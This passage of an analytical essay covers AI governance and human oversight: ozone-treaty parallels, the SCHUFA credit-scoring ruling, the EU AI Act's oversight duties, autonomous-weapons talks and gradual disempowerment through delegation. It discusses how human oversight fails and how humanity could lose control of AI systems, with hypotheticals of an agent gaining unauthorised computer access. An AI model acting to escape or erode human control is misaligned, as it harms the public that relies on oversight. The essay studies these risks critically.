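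The incentives of states also differ. Cass Sunstein's "Of Montreal and Kyoto" (2007) reports the American government's estimates from before the treaty, which put the cost of compliance to the United States at $21 billion and the benefits at almost $3.6 trillion, mainly from preventing skin cancer. If no other country had acted, the benefits would still have been about $1.4 trillion, or 65 times the cost, so it made sense to cut CFCs whatever the rest of the world did. But a state that slows its AI companies on its own may fall behind. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, holds that keeping the lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

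But the comparison with ozone could turn out to be closer than this. If a government believed that a certain kind of system would escape everyone's control, including its own, it would be better off not building one even if its rivals did, since each extra attempt would add to the danger. Much depends on whether governments come to believe this. In 1985, a graph of ozone measurements from one Antarctic station was persuasive. AI has no single quantity to measure like the thickness of the ozone layer, and experts disagree about what the evidence means.

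### What governments have set up for AI

The United Nations has created the closest AI counterpart to the ozone treaty's expert panels. In August 2025 the General Assembly established a 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss the panel's findings. The panel reviews existing research and reports once a year, but it is not allowed to prescribe policies. Neither body deals with military uses. The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The Assembly scheduled meetings of the Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027, but gave the participants no power to set limits.

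This leaves out the step from knowing to deciding. The United States is also in the opposite position. It pressed for strong limits on CFCs in 1987, but now has most of the leading AI companies. With one vote per country, even a 117 to 2 majority can achieve little when one of the two opposing countries is indispensable.

The United States prefers to deal with China directly. After President Donald Trump met President Xi Jinping in September 2026, the White House announced a channel for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents and a separate dialogue about risks and benefits. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI, and claims that both leaders agreed on the term. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the announcement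 did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would have to tell the other.

Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describe what is still missing. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says that each government first needs a domestic system that makes companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before they tell each other, and would probably need technical staff for this. A likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's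 modest results may be close to the most the two countries can manage at present.

The United States and China have added a little since then. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes Bessent as saying in November that the dialogue had begun and that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. Xi and Joe Biden, Trump's predecessor, had already affirmed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

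Bessent's wording leaves unclear which military decisions the principle covers. In one sentence, as AsiaOne quotes it, he applies the principle to "any military decisions that SI makes" and then says that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". A drone that picks its own target on an ordinary patrol might violate the first version but satisfy the second. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by the Chinese government's news agency that Xi spoke more broadly of ensuring that AI stays under human control. Neither leader's statement specifies which humans should have control. An American general and a Chinese general could each control the weapons they were firing at each other while humanity as a whole controlled very little.

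The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* describes a pledge of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough, in the same week Washington tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. According to AsiaOne, Xi and Trump are next due to meet in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The third arrangement is a White House accord on superintelligence, which Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported it under the headline *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a dedicated board committee. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

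The ozone treaty and the three arrangements for AI compare as follows.

| | Ozone treaty | UN panel and Dialogue | US–China dialogue | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Atmospheric monitoring and regular assessments | Yearly review of research | Incident warnings, with no public threshold | Internal controls and outside auditors |
| Deciding | States set numerical limits | States discuss findings | Leaders agree on principles | Companies accept commitments |
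| Enforcing | Trade restrictions, and money for compliance | No power to enforce | No announced penalty | No legal force |
| Correcting | Two-thirds of voters can tighten limits for all | No limits to tighten | Both must agree | Each signatory must agree |

The accord's auditors might learn more about a dangerous model than the UN panel could, because they would work inside the company. But a company can ignore an auditor or leave the accord, and the public has no say in either decision. The US–China dialogue involves the two governments best able to stop such a model, but even if each speaks for everyone it governs, together they represent only a little over a fifth of the world's people.

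Governments could copy the ozone procedure for AI by agreeing on a measurable limit, such as the computing power anyone may use to train one model, and letting a qualified majority lower it for all of them. They would first have to settle whether the United States and China could each block a change, as the large consumers of CFCs once could. Speed would also be a problem, because with six months' notice before a meeting and six months' delay after it, a tighter limit would normally take at least a year to come into force. That was quick enough for CFCs, which take years to reach the stratosphere, but an AI company can train and release several models in a year.

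## Laws that require a human decision: credit scoring and autonomous weapons

Some laws on automated systems require a human to make or approve the decision, rather than limiting what a machine may do. EU data protection law does something like this for loans, and campaigners want a treaty to do it for autonomous weapons. Such a rule doesn't guarantee that a human is in control.

In Britain, a bill becomes law only with the monarch's assent. The last monarch to refuse was Queen Anne in 1708, over a bill to arm a Scottish militia, and even she was following her ministers' advice. Walter Bagehot wrote in *The English Constitution* (1867) that Queen Victoria would have to sign her own death warrant if both Houses of Parliament sent it to her. The monarch has formal control over legislation but almost no effective control.

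Three centuries without a royal refusal don't prove this by themselves. George W. Bush vetoed no bills between January 2001 and July 2006, so his record then matched Elizabeth II's. But when he vetoed a stem cell research bill, it failed. Congress had always known he could veto bills and had presumably dropped or rewritten some to avoid it.

Someone who signs off on a decision is in control only if their refusal would change the outcome and they would refuse when they had reason to. A king isn't in control if Parliament would abolish his veto as soon as he used it. A bank clerk who could refuse any loan but never reads the file isn't in control either, because they wouldn't know when to refuse.

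### The SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human intervene and can contest the decision.

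The word "solely" suggests that putting a clerk between the machine and the applicant would be an easy way around the rule. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on a similar arrangement in December 2023.

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) concerned SCHUFA, a German company that rates people's creditworthiness. SCHUFA assigns each person to a group with similar characteristics and predicts from the group's past behaviour how likely the person is to repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

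If SCHUFA was right that only the lender had made a decision, nobody could be made to explain the refusal to OQ. SCHUFA couldn't be made to explain a decision it hadn't made, and the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. A court in Wiesbaden therefore asked the CJEU whether the score could itself be the decision.

The CJEU held that it could. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically, and the judges read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability. They relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse a consumer with too low a score "in almost all cases" to conclude that the score affected people significantly. If a lender draws strongly on a score, producing that score is itself an automated decision, which the GDPR prohibits unless an exception applies. The judges said that companies could otherwise get around Article 22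 by treating the score as mere preparation.

Verfassungsblog (2023) finds it less clear that a score is a decision than that the other conditions were met. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* concludes more broadly that bank staff's involvement made no difference, because they followed the scores in almost every case.

This is much better than checking whether a human signed the letter. But a bank can agree with a score without depending on it. Suppose staff at one bank read every file and reject 97 of 100 applicants with low scores, because those 97 have small incomes and large debts. Staff at another bank reject the same 97 without reading the files. The banks have identical records, but only the second lets the score decide. To tell them apart, we would have to change the score, leave the rest of the file alone, and see whether the decision changes. The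 CJEU didn't need to do this, since the Wiesbaden court had already said that the score normally determines whether a lender offers a contract. A later court may need to if a bank claims that its staff merely happen to agree with the scores.

### What Article 14 requires of an overseer

The EU's AI Act takes a different approach and specifies what an overseer must be able to do. Its Article 14 covers high-risk AI systems, a class that should include those that assess people's creditworthiness, according to the preamble reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the company that provides a system must make it possible for overseers to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

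- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or stop it safely

When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

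Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but less than five weeks before that date, EU governments gave final approval to a postponement. *Artificial Intelligence*, an announcement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used for credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products.

The five abilities cover sensing, deciding and acting, the full loop that Chin and colleagues require for control. They let the overseer veto each output and often make corrections, but not steer the system, because other people have already chosen its purpose.

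The main weakness of the list is that people may not do what they are able to do. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act puts too much of the duty to prevent automation bias on providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of it. Context matters because a bank that gives its clerks thirty seconds per file can cause automation bias even if the software is well designed. Another article of the Act requires the bank to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. It is unclear whether a court would read "support" as including enough time.

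### Whether overseers catch errors

Ben Green's "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (2022) reviewed 41 policies that prescribed such oversight. He concluded that people can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies make faulty algorithms seem legitimate. He proposed that a government agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to democratic review.

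The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has since tested how professionals oversee AI advice. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair AI or a biased one. The participants were just as likely to follow the biased AI as the fair one, according to the centre's own summary (EU Policy Lab, 2025). The fair AI reduced gender bias in their decisions but didn't eliminate it.

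An earlier account of the project by EU Policy Lab (2024) reports that the overseers largely ignored the AI's advice, which suggests they weren't simply approving whatever it recommended. The two accounts are compatible, because an overseer who follows a fifth of all recommendations, good and bad alike, ignores most of the advice but is no more likely to reject the bad recommendations than the good ones.

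HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which people deferred much more. The 528 participants chose three of five job candidates to interview. Four of the candidates were equally well qualified, and their names and affiliations signalled their race. Participants chose once without AI, and then with suggestions that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers simulated the AI to control its bias. Participants chose in line with the AI's bias up to 90% of the time. Bias fell by 13% when they first took a test of their unconscious associations.

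This kind of comparison could distinguish our two banks, because the recommendation changed while the candidates' qualifications stayed equal. But the participants weren't making real hires, which may partly explain why they deferred so readily.

Judges seem to defer less. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites a laboratory study in which people changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another study, judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time, and other studies found that people often override such tools. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) mentions judges in Kentucky who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier practice.

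Frequent overriding is not evidence of effective control either. In "Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion" (2025), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied judges who could overrule an algorithm on bail. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm, so human oversight can work, but a judge's presence doesn't guarantee that it will.

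### How a reviewer can make a system worse

Suppose an AI scores 1,000 loan applicants and gets 100 of them wrong. A reviewer notices 10 of the errors and corrects 5, so 95 go through. She might leave the other 5 she noticed because an override means extra paperwork, or because nobody will blame her for a bad loan if she followed the score.

A second, equally good reviewer working independently would raise the share of errors corrected to 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. But two people who see the same confidently stated number will probably miss many of the same errors, so the gain would be smaller.

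A reviewer also overturns some correct scores. If she overturns 2% of the 900 correct ones, she adds 18 errors while fixing 5, and the total rises from 100 to 100 − 5 + 18 = 113. The bank can cite her 23 overrides as proof of active human oversight, although it would have made fewer mistakes without her.

More generally, let e be the share of scores that are wrong, h the share of wrong scores she corrects, and f the share of right scores she spoils. She reduces the number of errors only if

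e × h > (1 − e) × f

When 10% of scores are wrong, h must be more than nine times f. If the AI improves until only 1% are wrong, h must be more than 99 times f. A reviewer who spoils 2% of correct scores would then have to correct more than 198% of the errors, which is impossible. A reviewer who was useful at first can therefore do harm once the system improves, even if she is as skilled and attentive as before.

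She may well become less attentive, too. In the Gresham College lecture *Taming AI*, Jones (2026) describes how people shift from operators to passive supervisors and finally to disengaged passengers.

Sending the reviewer only the doubtful files would help. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, considers human judgement indispensable for ambiguous lending cases. If 40% of the scores in such files are wrong, h only has to be more than one and a half times f for review to do more good than harm, and even our reviewer would meet that threshold.

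The difference h − f measures how far her overrides depend on whether the score is wrong.

| Reviewer | h | f | h − f | Errors left per 1,000 files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 0 | 100 |
| Tosses a coin for each file | 50% | 50% | 0 | 500 |
| Our reviewer | 5% | 2% | 0.03 | 113 |
| A much better reviewer | 50% | 2% | 0.48 | 68 |

The coin-tosser changes half the outcomes but has as little effective control as someone who approves everything, because the changes have nothing to do with who deserves a loan. Our reviewer has slightly more control than either, but the bank would still do better with no reviewer.

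### Meaningful human control over weapons

The British organisation Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013. It wanted the phrase to exclude cases such as a soldier who presses the fire button whenever a computer prompts him to. Diplomats began discussing such weapons in Geneva in 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A formal group of government experts followed in 2017. In 2019 the treaty's members endorsed eleven guiding principles, which keep humans responsible for decisions to use these weapons but don't specify how much control they must have. The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which may not require anyone to approve each strike.

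Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that autonomous weapons select and attack targets without human intervention. A human activates the weapon but may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. A remotely piloted drone isn't an autonomous weapon if its operator chooses the targets. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest.

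Requiring approval for each strike would not guarantee control. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both of its crew. The system had classified the plane as an incoming missile. Soldiers made the decision to fire, but they had about a minute to make it and little information besides the system's classification.

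The CCW's latest review conference ended on 21 November 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), its members agreed to spend two more years "elaborating" a possible accord but did not commit to binding rules. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had hoped for a binding deal in 2026, and seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed opening negotiations. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group will develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The group had agreed before the conference on what it might contain. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weak outcome to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States, Russia and Israel.

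The CCW decides by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a rule. A month earlier, 163 states, or 84% of the UN's members, had backed a call for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly. By comparison, the ozone treaty lets two-thirds of the voting parties tighten a limit for everyone. At least 35 of the 163 states don't belong to the CCW, but the main obstacle is the consensus rule, which lets the countries most eager to build autonomous weapons veto the rules on human control over them.

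### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to make "meaningful human control" precise in "Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems" (2018). They proposed two conditions, tracking and tracing, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* summarises. Tracking requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human reasons. Tracing requires the behaviour to be traceable to a human who understood the system and could influence it, and who can therefore be held answerable.

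Human approval of each action is neither necessary nor sufficient for tracking. A ship's defences that fire only at objects approaching at the speed of a missile, and never when an airliner could be nearby, may follow the captain's reasons better than a sailor who has two seconds to choose. The Patriot battery had human approval to fire, but it didn't respond to the most important reason not to, which was that the plane was British.

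OQ's case shows how tracing can fail even when many people are involved, because nobody both understood the system and accepted responsibility for the result. SCHUFA's staff understood the score but said the decision wasn't theirs, while the lender's staff made the decision but couldn't have explained the score.

Tracing requires understanding and influence, so an organisation can't satisfy it by finding someone to blame. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls someone blamed for a machine they barely controlled a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. A clerk with thirty seconds per file and no access to the weights might lose her job over a bad loan even though she wasn't in control of it.

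The two conditions don't specify whose reasons are relevant. A bank wants to avoid bad loans. OQ wants someone to notice that her file contains an error. The public may want lenders not to discriminate, even when discrimination would be profitable. A score might respond to the bank's reasons but not to OQ's or the public's.

The same problem arises if a commander orders a massacre and his weapon does exactly what he intended. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, the relevant reasons are moral ones, so the weapon isn't under meaningful human control. That seems strange, since the commander can make the weapon do exactly what he wants. But if his reasons count as relevant, meaningful human control is no protection against massacres.

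### What a test would have to measure

An employer can test a single overseer well. It can slip files with known errors into her normal work and count how many she corrects, and also how many correct files she wrongly changes. Airports similarly project fake images of guns and bombs onto X-rays of luggage to see whether the screeners notice. The employer should also change the machine's recommendation while keeping the case the same, as the University of Washington did, to measure how much she simply follows it. Finally, the employer has to check that her overrides take effect and that she can make them without being penalized, since noticing an error is useless if a manager reverses her decision or punishes her for being slow.

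Wrongly scored files are hard to identify. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, considers an AI that watches recorded job interviews and rates each applicant's fit from 0 to 100%. The main risk is that it rates someone below their actual suitability. The employer can later compare the ratings with how well the people it hired do their jobs, but it never sees how the people it rejected would have done. A bank has the same problem with applicants it turns down. It could lend to a random sample of them to find out, but it would have to accept the losses.

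### From one overseer to a whole society

Part of this test can be applied to a whole society by asking whether outcomes depend on what the public wants or merely coincide with it. In "Testing Theories of American Politics" (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared what the American government did on 1,779 policy questions between 1981 and 2002 with what different groups wanted. Once they accounted for the wishes of affluent people and interest groups, those of average citizens had almost no effect of their own.

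However, J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017) found that middle-income and affluent majorities agreed on about 90% of these questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle-income group 47%. Average citizens therefore usually got what they wanted, but mostly on questions where the affluent wanted the same thing, so we can't tell whether average citizens' wishes made the difference. This is the same problem as with the two banks, and we can't rerun a country's history with different public opinion to find out.

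The test with planted errors is harder to apply to humanity's collective decisions, because somebody has to know which decisions are errors. While a bank can define a bad loan, no authority can define a bad decision by humanity without assuming what humanity wants, and there may be no answer to that question if majority preferences form a cycle. Estimating how often an overseer catches errors also takes many similar decisions, and a society may get only one chance at an irreversible decision.

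Even if every individual overseer passed the test, society might not be in control. Every loan officer in Europe could correct every score that was wrong by the bank's own standards, but none of them would have decided what those standards should be, or whether banks should score people at all. A society could also lose influence through many small delegations, even if each passed its own test. Conversely, a parliament may control how banks lend, because it can change the law, even if a loan officer controls nothing.

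We would therefore have to test the parliament as well as the loan officer. The postponement of Article 14 is weak evidence that EU lawmakers can still change their minds and have the change take effect, but it doesn't show whether they were responding to the public or to companies that wanted more time.

It is harder to tell whether lawmakers could still withdraw a system that hospitals, banks and ministries had relied on for years. Like the royal veto, that power might remain in law but be unusable in practice, and nobody would know until someone tried to use it. A government could find out with fairly little disruption by giving notice, switching such a system off for a day, and checking whether people can still do the work.

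## Gradual loss of influence through delegation

A country could become unable to withdraw its AI systems even if nobody seized power and every system followed its instructions. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this process gradual disempowerment. People hand over one task after another because AI does it better or more cheaply, and as the handovers add up, humanity loses its influence over the economy, culture and the state.

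The argument starts from why institutions serve people. One reason is that people direct them, by voting or by choosing what to buy. Another is that institutions need people's labour and cooperation, as OpenAI's board found in 2023 when the staff threatened to leave. A state also needs its people to have income or wealth it can tax. Even a dictator who ignores public opinion has reason to keep his subjects healthy and literate, because this makes them more productive.

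AI that does human work better and more cheaply removes the need for human labour. People whose work is no longer needed would have less money to spend and fewer ways to pressure their government, so their purchases and votes would also lose much of their influence.

States that depend on oil give some idea of what happens when a government needs its people less. In "Does Oil Hinder Democracy?" (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 states and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic. In "Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?" (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals didn't generally make a country less democratic. This evidence is mixed, and it comes from states that still need workers and guards, so it can't show what would happen to a state that needed almost nobody.

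### The economy, culture and the state

In the economy, people lose influence mainly when wages fall as a share of income. Suppose that share falls from 60% to 6% in a country while its economy grows tenfold. Workers can still buy as much as before, but they now direct roughly 6% of spending instead of 60%, so they have lost nine-tenths of their influence over what the economy produces.

In culture, AI could produce most of what people read and watch, and might change what they want. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is mostly critical of the argument, but accepts that AI could free cultures from having to keep people productive in order to last. Until now, a movement that persuaded its followers to stop working would soon have run out of money, but it might thrive if AI did the work.

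The state would depend less on its citizens for revenue, administration and force. If most of its revenue came from taxes on AI profits, it would gain little by pleasing people who no longer earned anything. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes an end point where people keep their voting rights and formal authority, but the actual power has moved elsewhere.

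Losses in one area make losses in the others harder to repair. A government might want to replace lost wages by taxing AI companies and giving everyone an income. But the companies have grown rich from the change, so they can spend more on lobbying and persuading the public. The government may also depend on them for most of its revenue and for its defence. Kulveit and colleagues think people might therefore notice the problem and still fail to stop it.

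The first people to delegate wouldn't feel they were losing anything. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* imagines a financial firm whose AI outperforms human traders, and politicians who win elections with the help of AI advisers. Their success pushes competitors to do the same. Later, when a company's board tries to overrule its AI, the share price collapses because the AI had a much better strategy.

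All this assumes that people have influence to lose. *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* objects that Kulveit and colleagues don't explain why they think present institutions are fairly well aligned with human interests.

80,000 Hours replies that despite wars and pollution, humanity has become more numerous, richer and longer-lived. These gains don't show that people were in control. Still, the argument doesn't depend on institutions being good. A badly treated factory worker can still strike, and he would be worse off if striking made no difference.

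### A hundred small steps

If people keep 98% of their remaining influence each time they delegate, after 100 delegations they have 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, of what they started with. If they keep 99% each time, they end up with 37%, and if they keep 95%, with 0.6%.

The later steps look the most harmless. The first delegation removes two percentage points of the original influence, but the hundredth removes only about a quarter of a point, because so little is left. Someone who objects at that stage will seem to be overreacting.

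This calculation assumes that people never regain any influence they lose. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, considers this the main fault of such scenarios. They include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down, and they show societies sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. In reality, people interpret what is happening to them, organise and resist, and a trend may stop or reverse.

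Even a modest recovery of influence would change the result. Suppose that at each step people lose 2% of the influence they have but regain 1% of the influence they have lost. Losses and gains balance at a third of people's original influence, so their influence never falls below that level.

However, people need influence to regain it, since a law restoring it has to pass a legislature. If the 1% recovery rate shrinks in proportion to the influence people still hold, their influence keeps falling towards zero. The number of delegations therefore matters less than whether people can still resist after the early ones. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect resistance, but not to expect that it will still work after most people have lost their economic importance.

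### When every step is a free choice

People can lose control even if they freely chose every step, because choosing each step isn't the same as choosing where the steps lead.

Suppose a hundred business owners can each gain £1 million a year by letting AI run their company. Each handover also slightly weakens everybody's influence, a loss that each owner values at £20,000. Whatever the others do, an owner comes out £980,000 ahead by handing over. But if all of them do it, each gains £1 million and loses influence worth £2 million. They all end up worse off than if none of them had handed over, even though nobody forced them and nobody made a mistake.

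The owners could avoid this with a binding agreement, as governments did to protect the ozone layer. As long as they can make one, they have some control over the overall outcome. If they can't, none of them controls it, even though each controls a company and the outcome consists entirely of their decisions.

Such a result can also happen without competition. In "The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer" (1990), the philosopher Warren Quinn imagines a man who wears a device that sends electric current through his body. Each week he can turn it up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never turn it down. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, so taking the money always seems worthwhile. He ends up in so much pain that he would gladly give back all the money to return to zero.

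The man could do better by choosing a maximum setting in advance and stopping there, even though one more setting would always earn him another $10,000. He gets into trouble because he judges each step by itself and cannot go back.

If people could foresee the whole sequence of delegations and still chose it, their decision to give up control would itself be an exercise of control. Whether they should be allowed to make that decision is a separate dispute.

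### Delegation that people can take back

People can delegate a decision without losing control. A patient who lets a surgeon decide how to operate usually gets more of what he wants. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, similarly holds that deferring to an AI is neither a problem in itself nor a sign of disempowerment. The more useful test is whether people can take the decision back without more difficulty or loss than they can bear.

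Delegation can become harder to reverse without anyone changing the arrangement. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, describes someone who asks an AI assistant for driving directions. The directions are usually right, so he stops checking them, and a year later he can't work out the route alone. He was free to ignore the advice on every trip, but Oberman argues that this freedom in each exchange doesn't guarantee anything about a relationship that lasts for years.

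A country that depends on AI for an essential service may find it hard to take back control. Suppose it lets an AI system run its electricity grid, where supply has to match demand every second. In the first year, the human controllers still work there and could take over within an hour. Ten years later, most have retired, and the country has closed the power stations they knew how to run. The AI now coordinates millions of batteries and small generators, which no team of humans could do by hand. The minister still has the legal right to switch the system off, but doing so would cut power to hospitals.

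Her right to take the grid back has become measurably less useful. She has reason to use it only if leaving the grid as it is would do more harm than taking it back would cost. If the cost is £1 billion, she will put up with up to £1 billion of harm. If it has risen to £200 billion, the company that supplies the system can do almost that much harm, by overcharging or neglecting the public, before it is worth replacing. Within that margin, people rely on the company's goodwill, and Pettit would say that relying on goodwill is not control.

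The country could have kept C low by paying 200 controllers £100,000 a year each to practise running a simpler version of the grid. This would have cost £20 million a year, very little compared with £200 billion. But the money would have looked wasted in every year without an emergency, and an operator that dropped the training could have offered lower prices.

Some delegations that look permanent can be reversed. In 2015 the US Naval Academy resumed teaching officers to navigate by the stars, having dropped the subject when satellite navigation seemed to make it obsolete. This was easy because the method still worked, sextants were cheap, and plenty of people and books could still teach it. The navy also didn't have to give up satellite navigation to relearn it.

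Other delegations are irrevocable for one person or company but not for everybody together. An accounting firm that goes back to human accountants will lose its clients if its rivals keep using AI. A law requiring every firm in the country to go back would solve that problem, but would leave those firms at a disadvantage to foreign ones. Taking back a delegated decision may therefore require cooperation among more and more people, and eventually among states.

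### At which step control is lost

In the sequence of 100 delegations, people's influence falls below half at the 35th step, but half is an arbitrary threshold. No single delegation marks the point at which humanity loses control, just as no single lost hair makes a man bald.

A population can lose its influence even if no exact point marks the loss. Edmund Burke observed in 1770 that nobody can draw a line between day and night, although light and darkness are easy enough to tell apart. Similarly, a population with 13% of its former influence has lost something, whatever we say about the same population at 55%. Whether anyone can be blamed for the loss is a separate question.

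It is hard to say when delegation becomes a loss of control, and this makes it harder to resist, because people usually resist when someone crosses a clear line. Citizens can gather in protest the morning after a coup, but no single step in a long series of delegations gives them an obvious occasion to do so. Those who take each further step can truthfully say that it makes hardly any difference.

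People may also lose control at a different time from when they can no longer afford to go back. In the grid example, going back may become unaffordable when the last old power station closes. That could happen while the AI is still doing exactly what everybody wants, so no complaint would prompt a check. A government that waits for clear signs of lost control may find them only after it can no longer act on them.

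Like Quinn's self-torturer, a government needs to choose a limit in advance. It could require, for example, that people be able to run every essential service without AI on 48 hours' notice, and test this every year. The figure is somewhat arbitrary, but an inspector could check whether the power grid meets it, while no one can say precisely how much influence humanity has.

### Evidence on lost skills

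Whether people can take back work they have delegated depends partly on whether they can still do it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested how AI assistance affects that ability in three experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, participants worked on fraction problems, some with an AI assistant that would give the answer if asked. After twelve problems, the researchers removed the assistant without warning. Those who had used it solved 57% of the last three problems, compared with 74% for those who had never had it.

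That gap is probably an overestimate. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people who were bad at fractions could pass this check with the AI's help, so more of them stayed in the AI group. The second experiment fixed this by testing everybody before the AI was available, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the figures were 76% against 89%.

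How people used the assistant seems to matter. In the second experiment, those who had mostly asked it for answers went on to solve 65% of the problems by themselves, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost as many as the group without AI. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so the two kinds of user may have differed in other ways.

These results don't show a lasting loss. The participants used the AI for 10 to 15 minutes and took the test immediately afterwards, and Liu and colleagues say they don't know how long the effect lasts. Part of the gap may exist because the AI users missed practice, rather than because they lost ability they once had.

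Evidence from real work is more relevant to a society. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which the doctors found at least one growth fell from 28.4% before the AI was introduced to 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so a change in the patients may explain some of the difference.

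A society can do well even when most of its members lose a skill, as long as some people keep practising it. Most people in rich countries can't grow their own food, but they are well fed because a few people can. The danger is that everyone stops. If the members of a profession stop practising and training recruits, and careers last forty years, then after twenty years about half of them will have retired and the rest will not have done the work for two decades. Society would then have to rebuild the skill from books and recordings, possibly during an emergency in which it is needed.

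Skill also doesn't guarantee influence. The doctors could all stay excellent and still have no bargaining power if hospitals never needed them. Experiments like these therefore provide some evidence about how hard it would be to take a decision back, but little evidence about whether institutions would keep serving people whose labour they didn't need.

### Owners and voters keep their legal power

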